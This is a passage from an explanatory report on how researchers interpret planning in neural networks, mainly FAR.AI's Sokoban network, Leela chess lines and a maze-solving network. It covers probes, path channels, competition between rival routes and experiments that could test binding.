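| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6 | The forward kernel carries the negative value down to 7 and cancels the mark there. |

At tick 4, "right" would also spread from square 4 to square 5, but the stronger "down" mark already on square 5 suppresses it through winner-takes-all inhibition between directions on the same square.

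The mark on square 7 was never part of a workable route, because the agent would have to stand inside the wall to push a box down from there. So not every mark present at tick 3 is part of a candidate route.

In the real network, the first marks usually cover several squares. The network runs three layers on each tick, and each layer has its own version of the plan.

### Backing out of a dead end

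The last two ticks of the example show a small case of what the researchers call backtracking. In ordinary search programs, backtracking means returning to an earlier choice and trying another option. The DRC does this with the same kernels that extend its routes. An extension kernel adds a multiple of one square's value to the next, so it carries negative values along the route as well as positive ones. When a route grows backward from a target and hits a wall, the forward kernels carry the negative value back toward the target.

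Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20-by-20 level. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn, and it went straight because the linear kernels are stronger. At the next wall it turned, and around tick 16 it ran into a second wall. The channel's value there became strongly negative. This negative value spread back along the route and weakened the choice to go straight at the junction. By tick 28, the network had found a route that worked.

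To check that the negative value caused the change, the researchers made it positive on the wall square. The network then failed to backtrack, and its plan ran through the wall. This is direct evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from one purpose-built level, and it remains unclear how often the network has to backtrack from a dead end on ordinary levels.

### Stronger kernels for larger boards

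If the signal weakens slightly each time an extension kernel passes it to the next square, a long route should fade before its two ends meet. The researchers saw this on a 40-by-40 version of the backtracking level, where the original network could not extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares.

To fix this, the researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. With no further training, the network then solved the 40-by-40 level. It also solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, although the original network had failed on one of 16 by 16. Such a small change may be enough because losses compound over a long route. For example, a mark that kept 80% of its strength at each transfer would be down to about 11% after ten squares. With kernels 1.2 times as strong, it would keep 96% at each transfer and about 66% after ten squares.

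The network's output layer accepts only 10-by-10 boards, so for larger ones the researchers replaced it with a 135-parameter probe that reads the next action from the last layer. The probe matches the original output only 77.9% of the time, but it was good enough for these levels.

When the kernels were strengthened by larger factors, the network could get stuck on a wrong route and fail to backtrack, and its activations became chaotic. On much larger boards, the plan faded again even with the change. Scaling all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. The successful change therefore supports the general account, but doesn't show that the path channels alone limit the length of a plan.

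### The same structure in four more networks

A single trained network might have learned an unusual solution by chance, so the researchers examined four more DRC(3,3) networks from separate training runs. They automatically labelled a channel when it predicted a type of move with an AUC above 0.95. On the original network, this method recovered the hand-labelled box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%, so its counts are approximate.

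The four networks each had 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels. All had extension kernels that work forward and backward, and most showed clear inhibition between directions, so the mechanism is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all four networks have the same architecture and were trained on the same game, and the researchers note that a transformer trained on Sokoban might learn a different method.

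### From the plan to the next move

The agent has to stand behind a box to push it, so the network copies each box route into the agent channels with a shift of one square. For each "box down" mark in L1H17, for example, one kernel adds an "agent down" mark one square higher in L1H18. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box.

The network must then select the first move from a path that may be dozens of steps long. The four next-action channels do this by marking the agent's square. Some of their inputs subtract the box channels from the agent channels, which leaves a strong value where the agent stands, and another input responds to the agent's position in the picture. Planned moves in other directions weaken each channel, so only the channel for the next move becomes strong.

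The new picture arrives at the first of a step's three ticks. By the second tick, one of the four channels strongly marks the agent's square. By the third, pooling fills the matching whole-board channel, and the output layer reads the move from there. Editing the channels that mark only the agent's square changed the action as intended in 98.9% of cases, almost as often as editing the whole-board channels.

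After each move, the network has to remove that move from the plan. The kernels that detect boxes and the agent in the picture often have the opposite sign to the plan marks, so when a box or the agent arrives on a new square, these kernels cancel the mark for the move it has just made. The rest of the route stays in memory, so the agent can continue along it without planning again from the start.

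### Activation strength as a kind of value

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward an agent can still expect. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of the path-channel activations plays a similar role. Extension kernels spread positive values along a promising route and negative values along a failed one. Where two directions compete on a square, the one with the stronger activation survives. The rest of the network can also favour or discourage a route by raising or lowering its activations.

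The network's activations least resemble a value function in how they treat route length. FAR.AI's training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so ten extra steps cancel the reward for putting a box on a target. A true value function would therefore rate the longer of two otherwise equal routes lower, but the researchers found that activation strength doesn't reflect length. The network still tends to take shorter routes, but only because a shorter route connects to the target first.

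The network also has no single number for a plan. The marks along a route have different strengths, which raise or lower one another until they settle, and each layer has its own set. This may be why a 2024 search for a value attached to each plan found nothing. The DRC does have a separate output trained to predict future reward, which the researchers think probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, information about length comes from the number of marks rather than their strength.

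Moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can make the network choose a different plan, even when the new plan is no better. Some of the network's choices therefore don't seem to involve evaluation.

The researchers' wording has varied. The full title of *Interpreting learned search* includes the phrase "transition model and value function", but the abstract of the published version mentions only part of a transition model and a "planning-like algorithm". In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the weaker phrase "sort of a value function".

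The slides present the DRC as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained for. Such a search needs a criterion for choosing between plans, and the DRC seems to choose by how strongly and how soon a route connects a box to a target. It is debatable whether this counts as evaluating a plan, since the network could do it without predicting the plan's reward. So when two routes in the path channels differ in strength, an observer cannot assume that the network expects the stronger one to earn more reward.

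## Rival routes in the Sokoban network before one wins

A DRC's stored routes change quickly at the start of a level, so a route the agent never takes may be readable for only a few ticks. Such a route counts as a rival only if another route for the same box was active at the same tick. Most published examples of discarded routes do not meet this condition.

### Plans that replace one another

Bush and colleagues designed levels in which the obvious route for a box does not work, then used their probe to draw the planned box routes at successive ticks or steps. In one of their five examples, a corridor leads down from a box towards a target. At the first tick, the probe shows the box going straight down the corridor. But the box would then block the corridor, so the agent could not get round it to push it to the target, or reach a second box and target in the lower left. Within a few ticks,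 a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces the short one.

In the other four examples, the agent couldn't make one of the pushes that the short route needs, usually because it can't get to the right side of the box. Bush and colleagues interpret all five examples as the agent evaluating a plan and rejecting it. The drawings show that one route replaced another, but the researchers inferred the reason from the level. In the corridor example, the short route fails for its own box and also cuts off another, so the example can't show which problem the network detected.

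Five more examples involve two boxes and one target. On one level, the probe decodes routes for the first three ticks that take both the upper-left box and the lower-left box to the leftmost target, the only one the upper-left box can reach. Over the next two ticks, the lower-left box gets a new route to a target at the top. The lower-left box's two routes are successive plans, but during the first three ticks the network holds routes for the two boxes that the agent could not both carry out.

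Networks also abandon parts of routes on levels that weren't designed to make them do so. Taufeeque and colleagues searched 512 levels for moments when a route mark in FAR.AI's network lost more than half its strength in one step, just after the value on a neighbouring square had turned negative. This happens when the network backs out of a dead end. When they made the negative value positive, the mark kept its strength in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for moves due soon. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in those channels, including competition between directions.

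### Routes for different boxes

Bush and colleagues also show the DRC extending routes in parallel. On one level, it extends two routes backward from the two topmost targets during the second tick. The DRC can work on all its boxes in the same tick because a convolution updates every square at once, whereas standard planning programs extend one position at a time.

These routes are parts of a single solution, not rivals. When Bush and colleagues gave their agent levels with five or six boxes, more than its training levels had, the probe showed routes for those boxes too. The number of separate routes would therefore have risen with the number of boxes, even if the network had only one plan per box.

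### Two routes for one box

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported that they had not found the network holding several plans at once, or a mechanism for comparing plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, also by Taufeeque and colleagues, studied the same trained network and found it holding two plans at once. They built a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. To see both routes, they added one "box down" channel to one "box right" channel.

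Both routes are visible at step 0, tick 1 (the second tick of the level, since numbering starts at 0). The two channels have similar values on the box's square. The extension kernels lengthen both routes over the next few ticks, but by step 1, tick 2, "down" has won on that square. This takes about four ticks, and the agent acts only once every three.

This is more direct evidence of rivals than Cruz's result for Leela, because both routes appear in one position at one tick, whereas Cruz's result averages over many puzzles. But it comes from a single level built to produce a tie. The marks at the tick when both routes first appear also depend heavily on the kernels that process the picture, so they don't show that the network has traced either route to the end.

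The network settles on one route through winner-takes-all inhibition. On each square, the short-term channels for different directions have negative connections with one another, so a strong "down" value lowers "right" and vice versa. Each channel also has a positive connection to itself. A sigmoid function, which pushes values towards 0 or 1, then helps turn a small lead into a clear result. On the tied level, "down" wins because its connection to itself is stronger than the one for "right".

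To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels that connect the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, and both routes stayed active. In their conference slides, they describe the network in this condition as unable to select a plan. Both accounts concern the stored plan, not which way the agent then pushed the box. The ablation still shows that the network can maintain two routes for one box and that inhibition normally removes one of them.

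The inhibition appears early in training. The researchers measured it with the score

(*self* − *cross*) / ( |*self*| + |*cross*| ),

where *self* is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and *cross* is the average weight between different directions. The score jumps from −1 to +1 at around 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. The jump looks more sudden than the change behind it, because the score is exactly +1 whenever *self* is positive and *cross* is negative, however small they are. The weights themselves kept growing, to about 0.5 for *self* and 0.2 in size for the inhibition.

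### A two-channel example

An invented example with simple numbers shows how a small lead grows. Let *D* and *R* be the strengths of "down" and "right" on the box's square. At each tick, each direction receives an input of 0.5, keeps its old value and loses the value of its rival:

*D* ← 0.5 + *D* − *R*,  *R* ← 0.5 + *R* − *D*.

Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1. Suppose that "down" starts slightly ahead.

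| Tick | *D* with inhibition | *R* with inhibition | *D* without inhibition | *R* without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With inhibition, the lead doubles at each tick until "right" is gone. Without inhibition, both directions rise to full strength, just as both routes stayed active in the ablation. The real network has several channels for each direction, and their connections act through gates, so the example reproduces only the general pattern.

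If both directions start at exactly 0.50, neither gains a lead. Giving "down" a slightly stronger connection to itself, say 1.1 instead of 1, breaks the tie. After one tick the values are 0.55 and 0.50, and after two they are about 0.61 and 0.45.

A losing direction can also recover, because it keeps receiving input after it loses. If "down" has won and then meets a dead end, its input changes from 0.5 to −1. "Down" falls to 0 at the next tick, and "right" rises to 0.5 and then to 1 over the following two ticks. Something similar happened at the junction on the 20-by-20 backtracking level.

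Without such a setback, a new route is unlikely to win. When *D* is 1 and *R* is 0, even doubling the input to "right" leaves *R* at 0. This might explain a puzzling result from Bush and colleagues, who removed a wall during play to open a shorter route for a box. The agent's plan switched to the new route in three of their five examples, but not in the other two. They suggest that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones. Inhibition from an established route could have the same effect without any record of which routes are complete. However, they studied a different network, and this explanation hasn't been tested on it.

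Bush and colleagues could also make their agent take a longer route by editing its activations. On levels with a short and a long route for one box, they added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 56 to 81% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 4 to 32% for edits based on random probes. The network filled in the rest of the long route, but it may have done so only after the edit, so the result is not evidence that the long route was already a candidate.

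### Why the 2024 study found no rivals

Both studies used the same FAR.AI network, so the different findings must come from how the researchers studied it. They changed the levels, the moments they examined and the way they read the activations.

The 2024 study included a level with a tie between two paths for the agent, rather than two routes for a box. The agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. When Taufeeque and colleagues used their agent probe to edit the activations at the first step, the agent committed to whichever path they chose. This suggests that the two paths were nearly equal in strength. But their drawing of the level adds up the probe's arrows over the whole episode, so it can't show whether both paths were present at the same tick.

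Timing may also have mattered. The researchers left the first five steps of each episode out of the probes' training data because the plan was still forming, and the competition between routes on the later two-route level ended within the first two steps. They did apply the box probe to early ticks to measure how plans grow, but they measured the plan's length and accuracy, neither of which would identify a route as a rival.

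One way the probe can hide alternatives is through its training labels, which record only what the agent went on to do. If the network marks "right" on a square and then drops that route, the probe is penalized for outputting "right", even if it read the activations accurately. It may therefore learn to ignore activations specific to rejected routes.

The probe also chooses only one of five answers for each square, so it can't report that a box might move either down or right from that square. The drawing below shows an invented case in which a box at B can reach the target T by going either way around a rectangle.

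```
B  →  →  ↓
↓  .  .  ↓
↓  .  .  ↓
→  →  →  T
```

Each route takes six pushes, and the two routes share only the box's starting square. If "down" is slightly stronger there, the probe outputs "down". It can still mark the other five squares of the right-hand route, but this chain of arrows begins one square away from the box, so it seems unconnected to any box.

One of the 2024 measures of plan length counted the squares in unbroken chains of arrows that start from boxes. In this example, it would count all six squares of one route and none of the other. A second measure counted every square with an arrow, so it would include the remaining five squares but would not show that they form a separate route.

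The 2024 probe combined all three layers into one answer per square, which could also hide differences between layers. Bush and colleagues instead read each layer separately. They noticed wrong arrows that appeared briefly in only one layer while the plan in the others was correct, and they suspect that the agent was considering variations. They also point out that most wrong arrows disappear later. Ordinary probe errors might disappear too as the plan becomes clearer, so this doesn't prove that the arrows were candidates.

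### How a shared probe can reveal the route not taken

A probe that uses the same weights on every square can still detect activity off the chosen route. If it reads only one square at a time, it always gives the same output for the same activations, whichever square they come from.

Whether the probe detects a rejected route therefore depends on how closely that route's marks resemble those of a chosen one. If the network stores rejected routes in the same pattern but more weakly, the probe may detect only the squares with the strongest marks. If it stores them in a different pattern, the probe may miss them entirely.

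Leaving the first five steps out of training may even have helped the 2024 probe detect early rival routes. Those steps would have included many briefly active routes labelled "never", which could have trained the probe to suppress them. The later steps contained fewer such examples, so the probe should detect an early rival if its marks look like those of an ordinary plan. Neither study reports the obvious check of running the 2024 probe on the two-route level at step 0, tick 1.

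The limit of one direction per square is easier to overcome. The probe computes a score for each of the five answers before choosing the highest, so a researcher could also inspect the second-highest. Close scores for "down" and "right" would mark a square where two routes may be competing, though they could also reflect uncertainty in the probe. Reading the path channels directly avoids having to choose one direction, because "down" and "right" have separate channels and both can be active on the same square.

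Bush and colleagues also trained a simpler probe that predicts only whether a box will leave a square again, not in which direction. It did slightly better than the probe with five answers. They suggest that the agent may sometimes have chosen a square before choosing what to do there, as it would on a square where two directions compete. But choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among five, and that alone could explain the small gain.

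### Whether the contest counts as evaluation

Both routes in the two-route level are equally good, and a built-in preference for "down" decides between them, so the level can't show how the network evaluates routes. To find out which route the network selects when they differ, Taufeeque and colleagues used another level, where a box can reach its target by a left-hand route of 13 squares or a right-hand route of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting memory, but left out the last two squares of each.

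The network completed both routes and then chose the longer one, on the left. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the kernels that extend routes in a straight line, which gave the left-hand route a stronger activation when it reached the target. When they left three squares missing on the left and two on the right, the network chose the shorter route. They conclude that the network chooses the route closest to completion, whatever its total length.

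The longer route needs six more pushes. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, so this route earns at least 0.6 points less, which is more than half the reward for putting a box on a target. A system that compared the expected reward of the two finished routes would have chosen the shorter, right-hand one.

Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless argue that the path channels do some of the work of a value function. An appendix to their paper lists four parts of a search algorithm:

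- a representation of states;
- a model of which states each action leads to;
- a rule for deciding what to explore next;
- a value function for choosing a plan at the end.

They match parts of the DRC to all four. In the conference slides, the inhibition between directions appears under the heading "Value function (plan selection)".

Their case is strongest for ordinary play, where the network starts with no route in memory. If a route grows by one square per tick from each end, a 7-square route joins up after four ticks and a 13-square route after seven, so how quickly a route joins up is a good guide to its length. Breadth-first search uses the same principle, exploring all routes at the same pace and returning the first to reach the goal, without calculating a score for any of them. Few people would deny that it is a search algorithm, so the lack of an explicit score doesn't settle whether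 the DRC is searching.

Unlike breadth-first search, the DRC doesn't guarantee the shortest route, because its choice between routes also depends on factors unrelated to reward. Straight stretches carry a stronger signal than turns, and "down" has an advantage over "right". In the experiment with the planted routes, a head start could outweigh six extra pushes, which shows that the network doesn't compare total lengths. Because the experiment puts the network in an artificial state, it doesn't show how often this leads to a bad choice in normal play.

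The network also shows little sign of estimating a reward for each rival route. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the network's own estimate of future reward. A probe that read the whole board accounted for 97.7 to 99.7% of the variation in this estimate, depending on the layer, compared with 41.0 to 79.2% for one that read single squares. They found no pattern in the single-square readings that assigned values to different plans. A probe given only each channel's average over the board did almost as well as the whole-board probe, as one would expect if the estimate just counts marked squares. In that case, two rival routes would be counted like one longer plan, and the estimate could not rank them.

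As another reason to doubt that the network searches, the 2024 study reported that the number of thinking steps it needed for a level correlated only weakly with the number of positions examined by A\*, a conventional search algorithm. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because A\* examines positions one at a time, so its count rises with the number of alternatives. The DRC extends many routes at once, so the time it needs should depend more on the routes' length. Bush and colleagues found this kind of relationship on levels where the agent must avoid sealing off a corridor. Their agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three when it was 14.

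In the DRC, blocked routes lose strength and routes that connect sooner tend to win, so the network does not simply pick a direction at random. In that limited sense, it evaluates whether a route is open and how quickly the route can be completed. This does not meet the 2024 definition of search, which requires comparing predicted outcomes.

A stricter test would give one box two open routes that connect equally fast, one of which later traps another box. A probe would have to show both routes at the same tick before the harmful one faded, and the winner would have to change when the trap was switched to the other route. Bush and colleagues' corridor example comes close, but their probe shows the good route only after the bad one has disappeared.

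## Shared squares, move order and the limits of location

Researchers have mostly looked for rival lines and routes that use different squares, because an observer can tell these apart by where the network stores them. But candidates often share squares. In chess, two pieces may be able to move to the same square, two lines may share a landing square, and a single line may use the same square twice. In Sokoban, two boxes may cross the same square, or one box may cross it twice. An observer who sees a strong activation on a shared square can tell that a move is planned there, but not which candidate the move belongs to.

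### Two pieces, one landing square

Suppose that White has a knight on f4 and a queen on c2, and that both can move to g6. Leela's policy head can keep these two candidates apart because it scores a move using the vectors of both its squares. The difference between the scores is

*s*(f4) · *t*(g6) − *s*(c2) · *t*(g6) = ( *s*(f4) − *s*(c2) ) · *t*(g6).

Both moves use the same landing vector, *t*(g6), so overwriting it late in the network changes both scores. An observer who looked only at landing squares, where patching has its clearest effects, would count one candidate move instead of two.

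The policy head does not pair source squares with landing squares for later moves. The probes that Jenner and colleagues trained do part of this pairing from outside the network, but they can't distinguish the two lines either. The first probe receives g6 as the landing square of the first move, but not which piece moved there, so it gives the same output for the follow-ups to the knight move and the queen move.

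A line that returns to a square causes a similar problem. In a line that Cruz labels 11231, the fifth move lands on the same square as the first, so patching that square disturbs information about both moves. He found that patching the square had a larger effect in such lines, but he could not measure how much of that effect came from the fifth move. For his seven-move puzzles, he required the seventh move to land on a different square from the player's earlier moves.

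Cruz's experiment with two competing first moves excluded such overlaps by design and kept the opponent's replies off the squares of the third moves. The results therefore don't show how Leela stores lines that overlap on the player's squares.

A square can also have a large effect without belonging to any candidate on the real board. Cruz found that the effect of squares outside the puzzle's line rose in the last layer. This rise usually came from the landing square of the move Leela would choose on the altered board. Patching copies that square's vector from the altered run into the real one, where it probably raises the score of moves to that square.

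### Captures on the square of the first move

In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, the first two moves land on the same square, compared with 47% before filtering. These figures imply that the filters kept about 4.4% of the puzzles with a shared square, but only 0.8% of the others. The averages for Leela therefore come mostly from positions where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

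An appendix to their paper gives separate results for the two groups. When the first two moves land on different squares, most effects are much weaker but follow the same general pattern. The attention head L12H12, which often links the landing squares of the third and first moves, is an exception. In these puzzles, removing its other 4,095 attention entries does more damage than removing that link, and more damage than removing the same entries does across the full set of puzzles. The researchers suggest the head may do a different job here, though a less important one, since patching the whole head has a much smaller effect.

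They also used these puzzles to check whether the head links the third move's square to the first move rather than the second. When the first two moves land on different squares, cutting the link to the second move's square has even less effect than cutting the link to the first. They conclude that the first move's square is probably the important one in the other puzzles too.

This check works only in puzzles where L12H12 matters least. In the knight-to-g6 puzzle, the knight move and the pawn capture both land on g6. The link between h4 and g6 could help the network judge the knight move directly, or it could concern what happens after the pawn captures. Patching g6 or cutting the link can't separate these possibilities.

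### Squares that boxes cross twice

Bush and colleagues' Sokoban probe predicts only how the next box will leave a square. Suppose one box will cross a square going right and another will cross it later going down. The correct prediction is "right" until the first box has left the square and "down" after that, so even a perfect probe of this kind would miss the second crossing until the first was over.

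In FAR.AI's network, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish short-term channels, which mark moves up to about 10 steps ahead, from long-term channels, which mark moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. They hand-labeled 7 of the 20 box-movement channels as long-term, with at least one for each direction.

To see how short-term and long-term channels work together, the researchers averaged the activity of three "box down" channels of each kind on squares where a move in another direction came before a "down" move. Before the first move, only the long-term channels marked "down". The short-term channels began marking it once that move was over. This transfer works mainly through *j*, a factor in the product *i* × *j* that each layer adds to its cell state.

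The winner-takes-all inhibition acts only between short-term channels. If it also acted on the long-term ones, an imminent push to the right could erase the plan to push another box down from the same square later.

Taufeeque and colleagues also give AUC scores by how far ahead a move is. A score of 50% would be no better than guessing.

| Distance of the move | Channels | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Several short-term channels | Above 99% |
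| Up to 10 steps | Short-term box channels | Above 95% |
| Up to about 50 steps | Long-term box channels | Approaching or above 95% |

Even with these high scores, a channel can also give high values to wrong squares. If a box will move right from only one square on a board of 64, an AUC of 95% means that, on average, about 3 of the other 63 squares have higher values than the correct one. The AUC also doesn't test whether a channel can put two later moves in order, because it only compares squares where a move will happen with squares where it won't.

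Four networks from other training runs also had both kinds of channel. An automatic method found 2 to 5 long-term channels in each, compared with 26 to 31 short-term ones. Two channels are too few to have one for every direction, but the method probably misses some, since it found only 5 in the original network, where the hand labels list 8 among the box and agent channels.

The agent may also cross a square several times, and there is less evidence for how the network handles this. Only one of the 10 agent-movement channels is labeled long-term, and it marks only moves to the right. According to the researchers' informal notes, it lowers the next-action channel for "right" on squares where the agent will move right only much later. This would stop the agent from moving right too early when it first reaches such a square.

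### Later crossings and rival routes

Two sets of channels help an observer interpret two directions on one square. The table shows what the channels would contain in five cases if they followed this division exactly.

| Plan for the square | Short-term channels | Long-term channels |
|---|---|---|
| Right soon, then down much later | Right | Down |
| Down soon, then right much later | Down | Right |
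| Either right or down soon | Right and down, until one wins | Neither |
| Right and then down, both much later | Neither | Right and down |
| Either right or down, much later | Neither | Right and down |

The last two cases look the same, although one is a single plan with two crossings and the other is a choice between two routes. Since the long-term channels don't take part in the winner-takes-all competition, both marks could remain for many steps in either case.

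The real channels are also less neatly divided than the table suggests. One long-term "box up" channel stays active after the short-term channels already represent the same move, so counting the marks separately would count one push twice. Another long-term channel combines several directions and, according to the notes, seems to contain alternative paths. Removing it made solutions slightly longer on some levels. Long-term marks may therefore include candidate routes as well as pushes already planned for later.

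### Two routes that cross

Even when all the marks concern the same period, they may not identify the routes. In the invented level below, a box at B has to reach the target T. The network has traced two routes that cross at X, and B and X each have both "right" and "down" marks. The dots and the area around the drawing are open floor.

```
B  →  ↓  .  .
↓  .  ↓  .  .
→  →  X  →  ↓
.  .  ↓  .  ↓
.  .  →  →  T
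```

One route reaches X from above and continues down, and the other reaches X from the left and continues right. But the arrows also allow a box arriving from above to turn right and a box arriving from the left to turn down. An observer who follows the arrows therefore finds four routes, each with eight pushes, although only two of them were the real candidates.

The other two routes, which turn at X, would leave the same marks, so even a perfect map of the arrows would not show which pair the network had traced. Each further crossing of this kind doubles the number of possible routes. If two routes crossed three times, their arrows would be compatible with 16 routes.

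The plan extension kernels don't solve this problem. In the simplified formula for these kernels, each neighbouring mark in the same direction adds *a* to a mark on X, and a mark from which the route would have to turn adds *b*. If every arrow in the drawing has a strength of 1, then before inhibition and other inputs both directions on X receive

*a* + *a* + *b* = 2*a* + *b*.

This sum does not record where each part came from. Removing the "down" mark above X would lower "down" on X by *a* and "right" on X by *b*. Because *a* is larger than *b*, the route that continues straight would lose more support, even if the network had originally traced the two routes that turn at X. The kernels favour straight routes, but they don't store which entrance to X belongs with which exit.

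The agent may not need this information on such a level. Winner-takes-all inhibition selects one direction at B and one at X, and any combination takes the box to the target. The combination would matter if walls kept the agent from reaching the side of X it has to push from after a turn. The network could then combine the start of one route with the end of the other, producing a plan that the agent could not carry out unless other signals corrected it.

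### Binding and order

Besides location, an observer needs to know which squares belong to the same line (binding) and which of the moves on those squares comes first (order) to identify whole lines. Two chess lines can use the same landing squares in opposite orders. For example, a knight move to g6 can come before or after a rook move to h4.

In Leela, an attention entry runs from one square to another, so a link from g6 to h4 is different from a link from h4 to g6. In the head L12H12, the link from the third move's square to the first move's square mattered more than the reverse link, which suggests that direction matters, at least when the first two moves share a square. The head also carries information from the fifth move to the first or third in some lines, so a link shows that one move comes after another but not how many moves lie between them.

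Cruz's probes can often distinguish the third move's square from the fifth's. This is separate evidence of order, but it doesn't show that Leela uses this information to keep lines in order.

L12H12 gives mixed evidence on binding. The head mostly kept Cruz's competing lines apart, but it mixed the two mates in his handmade puzzle. In that puzzle, the first moves land on f7 and d7, and the third moves land on g8 and c8. The head links each third move with both first moves, so the links alone allow four combinations, as with the crossing routes.

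The pathways in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* are a more promising way to separate candidates that share a square, because they connect individual features, and two features on one square can belong to different pathways. But existing measurements of separation cover only rival first moves, not overlapping lines several moves ahead.

In the DRC, the extension kernels link neighbouring squares. On a route without crossings, the way they carry negative values back from a dead end works much like binding. At X, however, a negative value from the right-hand exit would spread to both ways in, though more strongly to the left one. The short-term and long-term channels give some information about order, but only coarsely. The agent also sometimes pushes one box partway, moves another and then returns to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues say their account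 does not explain how or when the network switches between boxes.

### Experiments that could test binding

In Leela, a test could use positions like the one with the knight on f4 and the queen on c2. Both pieces must be able to move to g6, but the knight move should depend on a rook reaching h4, and the queen move on a follow-up to another square, such as e8. An experimenter would patch h4 with its vector from a board where the rook's follow-up fails, then compare the two first moves using

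log( P(knight to g6) / P(queen to g6) ).

This value is the difference between the two moves' scores, which avoids the sum-to-one problem. If Leela binds the rook move to the knight move, patching h4 should lower the value and patching e8 should raise it. If information from h4 and e8 only makes g6 a better or worse square for any piece, patching either square should affect both moves' scores in much the same way. Suitable positions would be rare, and handmade ones might be unlike anything in Leela's training.

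For the DRC, researchers could adapt the probe that Jenner and colleagues built for Leela. The probe would receive the vectors of two squares, one just before a crossing and one just after it, and predict whether the same box will use both. It would be trained on ordinary levels in which two boxes cross one square in different directions. A comparison probe would receive only the board and the arrows. If the first probe did no better, the test would provide no evidence that the network stores binding beyond what the arrows imply.

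A causal test could then use levels with crossing routes. Walls would allow only the two straight routes in half of the levels, and only the two that turn in the other half. The experimenter would weaken the marks on one way into the crossing before either direction became dominant, then measure which exit's marks weakened more. If the straight exit's marks always weakened more, the network would be relying on its general preference for straight routes. If the affected exit depended on which routes the level allows, the experimenter would still have to rule out direct signals from the walls, for example by copying the crossing's activations into a level without those walls and repeating the test.

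## Square-aligned activations in mazes and other agents

Leela and the Sokoban networks store planned moves on the squares involved. In some maze networks, activity on a square instead indicates that the route will avoid it or that a reward is there.

### A maze network that fills dead ends

In 2022, Bansal and colleagues trained a recurrent convolutional network on pictures of mazes with a coloured start and goal. Its output is a picture of the same maze with the route in white and everything else in black. With *d* for the features of the input and *u* for the hidden state, each iteration computes

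*u*ⱼ = *T*( *u*ⱼ₋₁, *d* ),

and a last stage turns *u* into the output picture. *T* has the same weights at every iteration, so the network can run for longer on larger mazes. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, call it DT-Net. It had trained only on 9-by-9 mazes, but after 3,000 iterations it solved all their test mazes of the same type, including 100 of 99 by 99 squares.

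The training mazes contain no loops, so only one route joins the start to the goal. A simple procedure called dead-end filling solves such mazes. It repeatedly fills every open square that has only one unfilled neighbour, except the start and the goal, until none are left. In the invented maze below, S is the start, G is the goal and # is wall. The letters a to e mark the route, and the numbers mark a side branch.

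```
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  S  a  b  1  2  3  4  #
#  #  #  c  #  5  #  #  #
#  G  e  d  #  6  7  8  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
```

| Round | Squares filled | Open squares left | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 8 | 13 | Both tips of the branch have only one open neighbour. |
| 2 | 3, 7 | 11 | The filling moves inward. |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | Square 2 stays open because 1 and 5 are still open. |
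| 4 | 5 | 9 | The longer arm is now full. |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | The junction has only one open neighbour left. |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | Only S, a, b, c, d, e and G remain. |

If a network works this way, a mark on square 4 means that the route does not pass through it. The mark has no direction and doesn't belong to any route. After round 3, squares 1, 2 and 5 are open only because the filling has not reached them. They are still connected to the start, so a drawing of the open squares would look like a candidate path from S to 5, even though the network has never traced one. By contrast, when FAR.AI's Sokoban network backs out of a dead end, it removes a route it had previously marked.

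DT-Net's mistakes are good evidence that it does something similar to dead-end filling. An extra open square connecting square 4 to square 8 would create a loop in the side branch. Every square except S and G would then have at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling would leave all 16 open squares in its answer. DT-Net also leaves loops in its output. Knutson and colleagues tested 143,000 mazes, with and without loops, and found that DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling in 98.8% of them, including some where both were wrong. If a loop offers two routes to the goal, dead-end filling keeps both without comparing them.

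DT-Net does not fully match dead-end filling. When the start has more than one open neighbour, dead-end filling still works, but DT-Net's accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes falls from 100% to 72%. Two procedures can also produce the same final picture by different steps. Knutson and colleagues cite some evidence about the steps from earlier work by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Knutson's group also trained new copies of the network on mazes with a few loops. These copies solved far more mazes with loops but did worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could not identify the procedure the copies had learned.

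DT-Net's hidden state also keeps changing after the network has found the answer. On 39-by-39 mazes, which the network solves perfectly, it ended up alternating between two hidden states from one iteration to the next in all 100 tests. An observer could mistake this alternation for hesitation between two routes.

### Pictures that show several routes or moves

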